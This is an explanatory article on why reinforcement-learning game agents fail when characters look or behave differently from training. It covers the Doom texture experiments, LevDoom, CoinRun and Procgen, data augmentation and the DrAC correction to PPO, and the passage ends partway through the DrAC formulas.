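# How game-playing agents cope when characters look or behave differently from training

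## What can change between the game an agent learned and the game it plays

A game-playing agent is a program that chooses the moves or button presses in a game. Many of the best-known agents learned by playing a game repeatedly while a learning algorithm adjusted them towards whatever raised the score. Agents built this way have outscored expert players at several Atari games and, with look-ahead search added, beaten champions at Go.

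*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers have mostly tested game-playing agents on the same game they trained on, and that agents that do well there often do badly on slightly adjusted versions. The adjustment may be to how the game looks, such as repainted walls or a monster with a new costume, or to how the characters act, such as an enemy that waits where it used to charge. How well a trained agent copes with such changes is called its generalisation. Changes in appearance and changes in behaviour make different demands on an agent.

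### Learning from reward

The agents learn by reinforcement learning, and *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) defines its basic terms. At each moment the game is in some state, which includes where everything is, how fast it moves, and how much health is left. The agent takes an action, the game moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number such as points gained or lost. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns what it observes into an action, or into a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest total reward, usually counting later rewards slightly less than immediate ones.

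The agent isn't given a list of correct moves and must find them by trial, so it sometimes has to try actions other than the one that currently looks best. A common method is to pick a random action a small share of the time, such as 10%. Because the agent learns by trial, all its training data come from its own play in the training version of the game. In a game with few states, a program can store a value for each state in a table. Screen images are too numerous for that, so the agent uses a neural network instead, which returns an answer for any image, including images unlike any it trained on. Plaat writes that the network assigns an unseen state "some (hopefully appropriate) value or class".

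### From the screen to an action

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their agent the screen, the reward, a signal for the end of the game and the set of possible actions, but no access to the game's internal memory. The agent used a pixel policy, which is a policy whose only input is the image on the screen. The researchers converted each frame to greyscale, shrank and cropped it to 84 by 84 pixels, and stacked the last four frames, because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is heading.

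The stack then goes into a convolutional network. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes such a network as sliding small learned filters across an image to detect local patterns. In Mnih and colleagues' version, the first layer has 16 filters, each 8 pixels square, and the second has 32 filters that detect patterns in the first layer's output. A layer of 256 units combines the results, and the last layer has one output for each legal action.

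The filters respond to arrangements of light and dark, and no part of this pipeline is designed to represent a "monster" or a "ball". If the training game always draws the monster the same way, the agent can earn the reward by relying on details of that drawing. Repainting the monster changes the numbers that enter the first layer. Whether the agent's action also changes depends on which details the filters happened to learn.

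Two algorithms for training such networks recur in the cases that follow. One is the deep Q-network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues introduced. The network estimates the value of each action, meaning the total future reward from taking it now and playing well afterwards. After a step of play, the algorithm adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, and moves its earlier estimate slightly towards that sum. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from efficiently.

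Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that alternates between playing a batch of steps and using that batch to improve the policy. Actions that turned out better than expected become more probable, and those that turned out worse become less probable. Very large updates can ruin a policy, so PPO removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old probability outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose the old policy jumped in some situation with probability 0.5 and jumping went well. The objective then improves as that probability rises to 0.6, but raising it further in that round brings no more improvement.

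Both algorithms optimize only for reward in the training version of the game, so an agent can learn a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but isn't what makes that action right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Pong agents inferred the ball's height from the enemy's paddle.

### The same game, drawn differently

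A game can be described in four parts: a hidden state s, which the computer keeps in memory; rules, which give the probability of each next state; a reward; and a renderer, which turns the hidden state into an image. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) defines a visual shift as a change in the renderer that leaves the hidden states, the rules and the reward the same.

A visual shift doesn't change a game's rules or reward, so the best action in each hidden state stays the same. If a pit lies just ahead, the agent should jump whether the pit is black or purple. Cherepanov and colleagues prove that a visual shift can hurt a pixel policy only by changing which actions it picks in each hidden state. The aim is therefore invariance, which means responding the same way to situations that differ only in irrelevant features.

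This holds only if the new image still contains the relevant information. If the new lighting hides the pit altogether, jumping is still the right action, but that cannot be inferred from the pixels. Appearance can also matter. In Pac-Man the ghosts turn blue when the player can eat them, and an agent that responded the same way to every colour would flee ghosts it could eat. Invariance is therefore useful only for some features, and either the designer or the variety in the training data has to determine which ones.

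### The same rules, a different enemy

Now add an enemy. The agent takes action a, the enemy takes action b, and the rules T(s′|s,a,b) give the probability of the next state s′ from both. The enemy has a policy of its own, m(b|s), which is the probability that it does b in state s. The agent controls only a, so what it experiences is an average over whatever the enemy tends to do:

P(s′|s,a) = sum over b of m(b|s) × T(s′|s,a,b)

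*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) gives this formula in slightly different notation and concludes that an agent can treat an enemy with a fixed policy as part of the world, like gravity, so ordinary DQN is enough. Many game enemies fit this description because they are scripted with fixed, hand-written rules.

But the agent has then learned to play well under P, which depends on m. Replacing the enemy therefore changes P, even though T stays the same. This is a behaviour shift, in which enemies or other players act differently but the rules of the game do not change. It can happen without anyone editing the game. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that if the other players are learning, an agent's expected score may change even when its own policy and the game stay fixed.

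A made-up example with two actions shows what is at stake. An enemy throws a rock either high or low, and the agent either ducks or jumps. The rules fix the agent's chance of surviving each combination:

| | Enemy throws high | Enemy throws low |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ducks | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Agent jumps | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In training, the enemy throws high 80% of the time. The agent survives with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 if it ducks and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40 if it jumps, so it learns to duck. If a new enemy throws high only 20% of the time, the agent survives with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34 if it ducks and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.70 if it jumps. Jumping is now the better action, even though the table hasn't changed.

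If the original enemy changes only by wearing a blue coat, ducking is still the right response, and an agent that ducks still survives 76% of the time. If the new coat makes the network jump instead, survival drops to 40%, and the fix is to make the network respond as it did before. That fix would do harm against the low thrower, where an agent that kept ducking would survive 34% of the time.

### One policy for every enemy, or a policy that adapts

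Invariance is therefore the wrong target when the best action may change. One alternative is a single policy that does tolerably against many enemies. In the rock-throwing game, an agent that ducks with probability 5/12 and otherwise jumps survives with probability 0.55 whatever the enemy's habits are, but this is 0.21 lower than it could achieve against the enemy it trained on. The other alternative is to identify the enemy and respond accordingly. Once the agent had identified the enemy, it would survive with probability 0.76 against the high thrower and 0.70 against the low thrower. Adapting gives better odds of survival in this example, but the agent needs time to watch, and an enemy may change its habits as soon as the agent has learned them.

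A policy needs some record of what has happened so far to adapt within a game. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy can adjust during play without further training if it takes the history of play as input, not only the current observation.

He and colleagues measured the difference in a small soccer game on a grid of 6 by 9 squares, against a scripted opponent with an attacking mode and a defending mode. They trained one DQN agent against each mode alone. They trained another against a random mixture of the two, and gave a fourth agent an extra network that took in a summary of the opponent's moves so far. These are the average rewards per game that He and colleagues report:

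| Agent | Against the attacker | Against the defender |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, trained against the attacker only | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| DQN, trained against the defender only | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| DQN, trained against both | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| With opponent network, trained against both | 0.870 | 0.486 |

Training against both modes removed the very poor result in the second row, but the agent did somewhat worse against the attacker. The agent with the opponent network recovered most of that loss. Both agents had met both modes in training, so the figures measure how well they tell familiar opponents apart and give little evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. The agents also received the players' positions as numbers, so the result doesn't test whether they can cope with changes in appearance.

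### Measuring a drop

The standard test is zero-shot evaluation, in which researchers put a trained agent in a changed game and record how it does without further training. The generalisation gap is performance in the training version minus performance in the changed version. Performance may mean average reward or success rate, which is the share of episodes (plays from start to finish) in which the agent completes the task. Papers also differ in how they express the gap. A fall in success rate from 80% to 60% is 20 percentage points, but Cherepanov and colleagues divide the difference by the training figure, which would make it 25%.

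An agent that plays badly in both versions of a game can still have a small gap between its scores. Kirk and colleagues observe that a policy acting at random is likely to have a gap of zero. They recommend reporting the gap only alongside the score in the changed version.

Raw scores also mean different things in different games. In Pong a match ends at 21 points and the score is the difference between the players. In Seaquest, a submarine shooter, scores run into the tens of thousands. Researchers therefore often rescale, so that random play counts as 0% and a human reference player as 100%:

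normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

*Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists the customary reference values, which for Pong are −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for human play, a range of 35.3 points. An agent that wins every match 21 to 0 has a normalised score of 100 × 41.7 / 35.3, or about 118%. A 15-point drop in score is 42% of the range in Pong but less than 0.05% in Seaquest. The usual human baseline is far below the best human players, as *GDI* (2021) stresses, so the 100% mark deserves some suspicion.

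The score for random play, which marks zero, can also change. Blüml and colleagues measured it again in each altered game. Suppose random play earns 200 points in a game and 2,000 in a variation where every prize is worth ten times as much. An agent that scored 1,900 points in both would be far better than chance in the first and slightly worse than chance in the second.

Even a careful score doesn't show why an agent does worse, since the changed game may simply be harder. In the rock-throwing example, the agent that keeps ducking falls from 0.76 to 0.34, a drop of 0.42. The best possible result also falls, from 0.76 to 0.70, so 0.06 of the drop comes from difficulty and the remaining 0.36 from the wrong action. The same comparison can be made for real agents in He and colleagues' soccer table, using the agent trained on each mode, its specialist, as the standard for that mode. The attacker's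 specialist scores 0.417 lower when it meets the defender, but only 0.024 below the defender's own specialist, so nearly all of the drop comes from difficulty. The defender's specialist scores 0.776 lower when it meets the attacker, and 1.169 below the attacker's specialist. Here the drop understates the failure, because the changed game offered more reward than the original.

A control run alone cannot show whether an agent's score fell because the game became harder. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) run trained agents from the same random seeds with and without a change, using both tampered Atari images and swapped-in teammates. The comparison isolates how much the change lowers performance, but that drop still includes the effect of any added difficulty. To separate the two, researchers need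 to know how well a competent player could do in the changed game. They can train a fresh agent there, as He and colleagues in effect did, or ask people to play it. Blüml and colleagues used human players, looking for changes under which people would hold or improve their scores, so that a harder game could not explain an agent's drop.

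## Doom: the same monster drawn differently

Doom (1993) is a first-person shooter, a game in which the player looks through the character's eyes and fights monsters. Researchers usually work with it through ViZDoom, an open-source platform that sends each screen image to a program and accepts button presses from it. ViZDoom also lets them replace the game's textures (the images that cover walls, floors and ceilings) and sprites (the flat images that represent monsters and items). Replacing either is a visual shift as long as everything in the game behaves as before.

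Publishers replace artwork too, for example when they release sharper textures for an older game. *Investigating Deep Q-Network Agent Sensibility to Texture Changes on FPS Games* (Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a trained agent could keep playing after such an update.

### One room, four sets of artwork

The test takes place in a square room. The agent starts in the middle of one side, and a single monster appears at a random spot on the opposite side and stays there. The agent can move left, move right and shoot, in any combination, which makes eight possible actions. It loses 1 point for each step and 5 for each shot. One hit kills the monster and earns 100 points. If the monster appears straight ahead and the agent fires at once, the score is 95. An average of about 75 means the agent goes directly to the monster and kills it with one shot. An agent that never moves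 or shoots scores about −240.

The researchers made four versions of this room:

- Basic has ViZDoom's default artwork.
- Caco has the same walls, floor and ceiling, but the monster has the sprite of the Cacodemon, another Doom monster, which is mostly red.
- Flat has plain colours everywhere, as if it were an older, cruder edition of the game. The monster is a dark blue rectangle.
- Animated has the Basic monster in a room with moving coloured patterns on every surface, as if it were a newer edition.

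They trained one DQN agent on each version for 5,000 episodes. The input was a single greyscale image of 64 by 48 pixels, and the network had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 512 units. Then came a zero-shot evaluation of every agent in every version, with the same list of monster positions each time. These are the average scores:

| Trained on | Tested on Basic | Tested on Caco | Tested on Flat | Tested on Animated |
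|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75.96 | 30.59 | 73.35 | −152.01 |
| Caco | 15.29 | 80.01 | −103.23 | −233.39 |
| Flat | −239.87 | −240.92 | 77.17 | −224.08 |
| Animated | −67.57 | −117.82 | −104.91 | 70.33 |

Every agent learned to play the version it trained on, but only one of the twelve transfers to another version succeeded, with the Basic agent scoring 73.35 in the Flat room. The Basic and Caco rooms differ only in the monster's sprite, yet swapping rooms lowered the Basic agent's score from 75.96 to 30.59 and the Caco agent's from 80.01 to 15.29.

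Added difficulty does not explain these drops. The Caco agent scored 80.01 in the Caco room, so a DQN agent can do at least as well there as in the Basic room. The Animated room seems a little harder, since the agent trained there scored only 70.33, which is 5.63 points below the Basic agent's score in the Basic room. But that gap is much smaller than the 227.97 points the Basic agent lost when it moved to the Animated room.

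The score of 30.59 also overstates the Basic agent's skill. Serafim and colleagues saw it wander left and right, shooting repeatedly until a shot happened to hit. The Flat agent stood still in the middle of all three unfamiliar rooms, and in two of them it never fired. In the Animated room, the Basic agent moved to the far left and kept shooting there, although the monster had the same sprite as in training. A network that attended only to the monster would have scored the same in both rooms.

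Redrawing a character is not always this harmful. In a 2D platform game, Cherepanov and colleagues found that changes to the agent's own character hurt performance comparatively little. In the Doom room, the redrawn character is the monster the agent has to aim at.

### Changing one object at a time

When a whole room changes, you can't tell from the score which part of the change hurt the agent's performance. In *Assessing the Robustness of Deep Q-Network Agents* (2021), Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues therefore put the same four agents into rooms that combined parts of two versions. They tested 24 rooms, including the four originals, for 200 episodes each, without training the agents further.

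The Flat agent gave the clearest result. It scored between 75.45 and 76.71 in the eight rooms with the blue rectangle. In the eight with the original monster, it did almost nothing and scored between −240.90 and −237.64. Swapping plain walls, floors and ceilings for the textured Basic ones barely changed its scores. Although the agent had seen only one background in training, it had learned invariance to these background changes but not to changes in the monster.

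For the Basic agent the pattern was less tidy. The table gives its scores after the researchers replaced one part of its room, or all of it:

| Part replaced | With the Flat version | With the Animated version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.92 | 76.92 |
| Ceiling | 64.25 | −88.53 |
| Walls | 80.16 | 57.28 |
| Floor | 76.74 | −152.02 |
| Monster | 77.79 | same monster in both |
| Everything | 72.70 | −140.79 |

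An animated floor alone hurt the agent's performance slightly more than a fully animated room. Serafim and colleagues suggest that the Basic agent can't tell the animated patterns from the monster, which fits its constant shooting. The effect of the plain ceiling is harder to explain, because the agent lost about 13 points when only the ceiling was plain, but the loss disappeared when the walls were plain as well.

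The Animated agent depended on the animated floor. It scored between 53.49 and 71.33 in the four rooms with that floor, and between −54.40 and −24.18 in the four without it. All eight rooms had the same monster, and the floor gives no information about where the monster stands.

The researchers also blended pairs of rooms. In a 25% blend, three quarters of each pixel's value comes from the Basic room and one quarter from the other.

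| Agent | Basic room blended with | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Caco | 76.92 | 68.14 | 51.58 | 48.54 | 29.46 |
| Caco | Caco | 16.55 | 63.45 | 75.42 | 78.69 | 81.00 |
| Basic | Animated | 76.92 | 79.36 | 73.15 | −133.25 | −140.79 |
| Animated | Animated | −54.40 | −51.60 | 22.47 | 64.74 | 71.33 |

The Basic agent's score fell with each step of the blend from the original monster to a Cacodemon. With the animated patterns, the agent played well up to an even blend, and then its score dropped sharply. A developer who tested only a mild version of that new artwork would not have seen the drop.

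Blending with the Flat room raised a technical problem, because ViZDoom can't draw half-transparent sprites and the blue rectangle extends beyond the monster's outline. The researchers made two versions of the even blend, one with a blue border around the monster and one without. The Flat agent scored 75.34 with the border and 28.23 without it. (The paper's text describes the agent as completely inactive without the border, which doesn't fit a score of 28.23.)

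### What the networks had learned

In the Flat room, an agent earns the same reward in every training episode whether it learns to "shoot the monster" or "shoot the dark rectangle", so training doesn't favor the more general rule. The agent's score in that room doesn't show whether it has learned the rectangle shortcut. The Flat and Basic agents scored similarly in their own rooms, 77.17 and 75.96 respectively, but only one of them coped with the other's room.

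Serafim and colleagues conclude that their agents learned patterns of pixel values rather than concepts such as "enemy", and that an agent plays better the more closely a room resembles its training room. Similarity explains the results for the blends with the Caco room well, but it can't explain those for the Basic and Flat agents. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the Basic and Flat rooms is the same in both directions, yet the Basic agent scored 73.35 in the Flat room while the Flat agent scored −239.87 in the Basic room.

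The 2021 paper gives only a hint about why the Basic agent copes, which is that the rectangle's colour relates to blue patches on the original monster. The networks received greyscale images, so they couldn't use colour itself, but dark blue turns into dark grey. A plausible explanation is that the Basic agent learned a loose cue that the rectangle also fits, such as a dark patch of roughly the right size at the right height. The Flat agent never saw a monster with any detail, so it could rely on a stricter cue, such as a large even block with straight edges, which the original monster lacks. The result with the blue border also supports this explanation. Serafim and colleagues didn't test it, though a room with a pale rectangle would have been a simple way to do so.

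The same uncertainty applies to the Animated agent's floor. The scores don't show whether its network learned to pick out the monster by contrast with the moving patterns, or whether its later layers simply adjusted to the numbers those patterns produce.

### How far the results reach

The evidence is narrow. Serafim and colleagues trained one agent per version, and two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights can produce networks that rely on different cues, so a second Flat agent might have recognised the original monster. The 2021 tests reused the same four networks, so they add detail about those networks but don't show that others would behave the same way. The network is also small, and the monster neither moves nor attacks. The scores show that an agent can fail in this way, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens or how large the drop would be in a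 full game.

*LevDoom* (Tomilin, Dai and colleagues, 2022) is a broader test with four scenarios. In Defend the Center, Health Gathering and Dodge Projectiles, the agent has to survive as long as possible, up to 2,100 steps. In Seek and Slay, it has to kill as many enemies as it can in 1,250 steps. Each scenario has a default version, level 0, and four levels of increasing difficulty.

According to Tomilin's *LevDoom* code repository, a version's level depends on how many changes it combines. These changes can affect the textures of walls, floors and ceilings; the size, type and rendering of enemies and items; the speed of enemies; the height of the agent's viewpoint; and obstacles on the map. In Defend the Center, for instance, one level 2 version combines stone walls with flying enemies, and one level 3 version combines resized flying enemies with mossy bricks. Dodge Projectiles relies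 more on changing the enemies, using the Doom monsters Barons at level 1 and Revenants at level 2.

Tomilin and colleagues report that some popular deep reinforcement learning algorithms failed in the modified versions, and that higher levels were progressively harder for them. LevDoom tests agents on much more than a single room with a motionless target, but it is less suited to finding the cause of a failure because most of its levels mix visual shifts with other changes. Faster enemies and new obstacles alter the game itself, and a different type of enemy may attack differently as well as look different. When an agent's score drops at level 3, it is therefore unclear how much of the drop is due to the artwork.

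### Training with many textures

The most direct remedy is texture randomisation, which varies the textures of the game's surfaces during training. If the bricks change between episodes but the best action stays the same, a network that relies on one brick pattern earns less reward, so training pushes it towards cues that work with all the textures. Data augmentation applies the same idea by altering the training images instead of the game.

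In 2016, Devendra Chaplot, Guillaume Lample and colleagues trained agents in ViZDoom with different amounts of texture variety. According to Serafim and colleagues, the agents were still fragile after training with only a little variety, but after training with many random textures they played equally well with textures they had never seen. This makes sense, since a network can learn a handful of textures one by one without finding anything they have in common.

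Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used randomised textures for a much harder task, full matches against the game's built-in opponents. They trained on ten maps and tested on three others. The agent killed 4.58 opponents for each of its own deaths on the training maps and 6.94 on the new ones. The agent handled stairs and changes of level badly, and the test maps had fewer of them, so the higher score isn't evidence that texture randomisation improved play. Lample and Chaplot write that randomising the textures helped their agent to generalise, but they give no scores for an agent trained without randomised textures.

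*From Video Game to Real Robot* (2019) used a set of 68 textures for walls, ceilings and floors. It also varied the field of view, the player's height, head bobbing and image brightness, because the goal was to move the policy from Doom to a wheeled robot with a camera.

All these experiments randomised the surroundings. This should help an agent like Serafim and colleagues' Basic agent when its floor changes, but there is no reason to expect it to help when the monster changes. The Flat agent ignored the difference between plain and textured backgrounds, but it still didn't shoot at an unfamiliar monster. An agent presumably has to see different monsters to learn that a monster can look different. The Doom task in *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) partly provides this kind of variety. The agent has to find either a card or a skull, each of which comes in three colours so that the agent can't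 rely on colour alone. The test rooms also have wall textures that don't appear in the training rooms.

Lample and Chaplot also tried to make their network represent enemies explicitly. Their first agents fired at random in case an enemy crossed the line of fire. The researchers then added a second task during training, reporting whether an enemy was visible, with the correct answers supplied by the game engine. Both tasks used the same convolutional layers, so the filters had to learn to detect enemies, and within a few hours the network was right 90% of the time. After 65 hours of training, the best ratio of kills to deaths was above 4.0 with the extra task and below 2.0 without it. The agent needed no help from the engine after training. This approach addresses the missing concept of an enemy more directly than random walls do, but Lample and Chaplot didn't test it on redrawn enemies,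 and a detector trained on only one set of sprites could fail on new ones too.

### Vision trained outside the game

An agent can also start with vision that it didn't learn from the game. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (Sax and colleagues, 2019) used networks from an earlier project, trained on about four million images of indoor scenes. Each network had learned one standard computer-vision task, such as estimating distance, finding edges or classifying objects. The networks processed the game's images, and the policy received their outputs instead of the pixels. Reinforcement learning trained only the policy, leaving the networks unchanged.

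A good representation should remove the differences between training and test images that don't matter to the task, and keep what the task requires. For example, a network that estimates distance should give much the same output for a brick wall and a mossy wall when both are three metres away. If it does, the policy receives inputs like those it saw in training, even in a room that looks different. Because the network is frozen, training on the game's reward can't fit its filters to the training textures.

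Sax and colleagues tested this in Doom with new textures. An agent that learned to see from scratch did best of all when it trained with many textures similar to those in the test, but its performance dropped significantly when its training had little or no variety. Agents with pretrained vision coped with the new textures even when they had trained without any variety. Sax and colleagues report this comparison, which Lample and Chaplot left out, as a graph without exact figures. The results suggest that texture randomisation works better if the developers can produce textures like the ones the agent will meet, and that pretrained vision is a substitute if they can't.

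However, the choice of pretrained network matters. In simulated buildings, features from object classification worked best for finding a wooden crate and features from distance estimation for exploring, but neither did particularly well at the other task. The Doom experiments showed the same kind of reversal. A distance estimator may be unaffected by wallpaper and still be of little use for recognising a target, so someone has to decide in advance which information the agent will need.

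More recently, Huang (2025), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in 3D Environments through Semantic Segmentation*, gave Doom agents a label for every pixel. Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel to a class, such as wall, shotgun or opponent, so walls of any texture should receive the same label. Huang trained PPO agents to play two-and-a-half-minute matches against eight built-in opponents. One agent received only the colour image, and another also received the labels. During training, the labels came from the game engine and were always correct. During testing, they came from either the engine or a separate segmentation network that predicted them.

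On the training map, the agent with only the colour image averaged 15.2 kills, while the agent with labels averaged 19.3 with perfect labels and 19.2 with predicted ones. Huang then changed the wall textures. The colour-image agent's average fell by 11%, while the average of the agent with labels fell by 1% with perfect labels and 5% with predicted ones. After a further change added moss to the floor, the colour-image agent's average did not change, and the agent with perfect labels fell to about the level of the one with predicted labels.

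The 11% loss is much smaller than the collapses in Serafim and colleagues' room, but the two can't be compared directly. Huang changed only a few textures slightly and left the opponents as they were. Huang's agent also saw larger images, in colour, and learned from a more varied game. Huang describes the test as a side experiment that needs repeating with other textures.

Labels also move part of the problem to the segmentation network that predicts them. Huang trained an agent on labels alone, and with perfect labels it averaged 15.2 kills on the original map, the same as the colour-image agent. New wall textures can't affect such an agent while the labels remain correct, because its input doesn't change, but they can make the segmentation network's predictions less accurate. Huang measured that accuracy by dividing the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area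 they cover, so that 1 is a perfect match. The network had trained on the original map only. When the wall textures changed, its score for walls fell from 0.979 to 0.944, and its score for opponents fell further, from 0.753 to 0.622, although the opponents' appearance hadn't changed.

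## CoinRun and Procgen: training on many levels and altered images

Serafim and colleagues trained each of their Doom agents in a single room, so the agents could learn many shortcuts. Random textures remove some of these shortcuts but don't change the room's layout. With procedural generation, a program builds every level from random choices, so an agent can train on thousands of different levels while researchers reserve others for testing.

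Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun for this purpose in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In this side-view platform game, a character runs and jumps from the far left of a level to a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and collecting the coin brings the only reward. A level also ends after 1,000 steps.

### What the generator varies

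CoinRun generates each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always produces the same level, so researchers can reserve levels for testing just by leaving some seeds out of training. The generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. It also picks the artwork. *Network Randomization* (2019) lists 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 player characters and 9 moving obstacles.

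*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes a version of CoinRun. The generator selects the backgrounds and artwork in every game, along with other features that depend on the game. In Chaser, which resembles Ms. Pac-Man, it builds the maze and places the enemies. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, it determines which enemies appear and when. In BossFight, it sets the order of the boss's attacks. Enemies in test levels can therefore act in a new order, but their behaviour is of the same kinds as in training.

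Researchers usually train an agent on 500 levels at the hard setting, or 200 at the easy one, and then test it, without further training, on levels drawn from the full range.

### Success against the number of training levels

For CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents with PPO for 256 million steps, on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels. One further agent got a new level in every episode and saw about two million in all. The researchers compared a small network with three convolutional layers, of the kind often used for Atari, with a deeper one. These are the success rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs:

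| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deep network, training levels | Deep network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
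| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a generalisation gap of about 33 percentage points, so 100 levels evidently isn't enough variety to stop an agent from relying on details of particular levels. With 4,000 levels, the deep network's gap was under 2 points, while the small network's was still almost 12. The small network's gap narrowed partly because it did worse on the training levels. Between 100 and 4,000 levels, its success on new levels rose by 11.6 points, while its success on the training levels fell by 9.3.

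Other Procgen games needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. Cobbe and colleagues noticed that in many of these games, enlarging the training set beyond a certain point also raised the score on the training levels. They attributed this to a natural curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help with others.

The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, where the agent had to finish one level to reach the next. This is close to how agents normally train on Atari games. The agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers put the levels in random order, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over. A rising training score in such a game is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned to play it.

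### Regularisation, and what it misses

Generating more levels isn't always possible, so researchers also use regularisation, which means changing the training so that a network fits its training data less closely. Cobbe and colleagues tried four common methods on CoinRun, with 500 training levels:

- L2 regularisation adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the network's squared weights. A factor of 0.0001 worked best.
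- Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. The best rate was 10%.
- Batch normalisation rescales the outputs of each layer by the average and spread of the current batch of images.
- Cutout covers random rectangles of the image with random colours, which makes it a form of data augmentation too.

Dropout, L2 regularisation, batch normalisation and cutout all improved generalisation, though dropout helped less than L2 regularisation. Combining the other three was only slightly better than using one of them, so they probably address much the same weakness. Adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than any of the four. The researchers either sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one or rewarded the policy for keeping its choices varied. They plot these effects but don't list the values. Switching from the small network to the deep one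 added almost 10 points at 500 levels.

But these held-out levels test new layouts much more than new artwork. Training and test levels use the same set of images, and with 500 levels and 34 backgrounds, each background appears in about 15 training levels. An agent could do well on the test and still fail if the artwork changed.

*Network Randomization* tested agents on CoinRun themes they had not seen in training. All ten agents had success rates of at least 93.3% with familiar themes. With unfamiliar ones, eight of them reached only 25.3% to 43.1%, and the paper concludes that regularisation, which had helped with new layouts, made no significant difference. The other two reached 76.7% and 78.1%. They had trained with random convolution, which varies the appearance of training images by passing them through a convolutional layer with random weights. This changes colours and textures but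 mostly keeps the outlines.

### Altering the training images

Data augmentation is cheap because it needs no access to the game's code. In its simplest form, added to PPO, it works like this:

1. The agent plays a batch of steps with its current policy. The program stores each image, the action taken, the probability the policy gave that action, and the reward.
2. The program alters the stored images at random. To crop a 64 by 64 image, for example, it adds 12 pixels on every side and cuts a 64 by 64 window out of the larger picture at a random position.
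3. The network computes its outputs for the altered images.
4. PPO updates the network with those outputs and the stored actions and rewards.
5. In testing, the agent receives unaltered images.

The method assumes that the same action is right for the original image and the altered one. This is safe when the image is shifted slightly, but it fails when the image is mirrored and the actions stay the same, because the button that moved the character towards the coin now moves it away. Recolouring is also risky in some games. In Procgen's Heist, each key opens the lock of its own colour, and in Plunder, the player has to recognise enemy ships by their colour.

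### Why this distorts PPO's update

Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in step 4. PPO works with the average of

[π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)] × A

where a is an action the agent took on seeing image s, and A is its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. The ratio corrects for the fact that the old policy chose the actions. At the start of an update the two policies are identical, so the ratio has to be 1. If f(s) is the altered image, the simple method replaces the ratio with π_new(a|f(s)) / π_old(a|s), which can be far from 1 before the policy has changed at all.

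Suppose a policy jumps with probability 0.8 on the original image and 0.5 on a recoloured version, and otherwise runs. The ratio then starts at 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for jumping and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for running, both outside PPO's band of 0.8 to 1.2. If a jump turned out badly, PPO should make jumping less likely, but it changes nothing because 0.625 is already below the band. If a run turned out well, PPO should make running more likely, but it changes nothing because 2.5 is already above the band. A run that turned out badly counts 2.5 times as heavily as it should.

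Using the altered image in both the numerator and denominator would make the ratio start at 1 again, but that is also incorrect. The agent chose its actions after seeing the original images, so the action probabilities for altered images are not the ones that produced the data.

### Penalising a different response

Raileanu and colleagues' solution is called DrAC, for data-regularised actor-critic. PPO usually trains two outputs: the policy, or actor, and a value V(s), or critic, which estimates the total future reward from the current situation. DrAC leaves PPO's own calculation to the original images. It uses the altered ones only in two penalties, one for each output:

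G_π = sum over a of π(a|s) × ln[π(a|s) / π(a|f(s))]

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))²

J_DrAC = J_PPO − 0.1 × (G_π + G_V)

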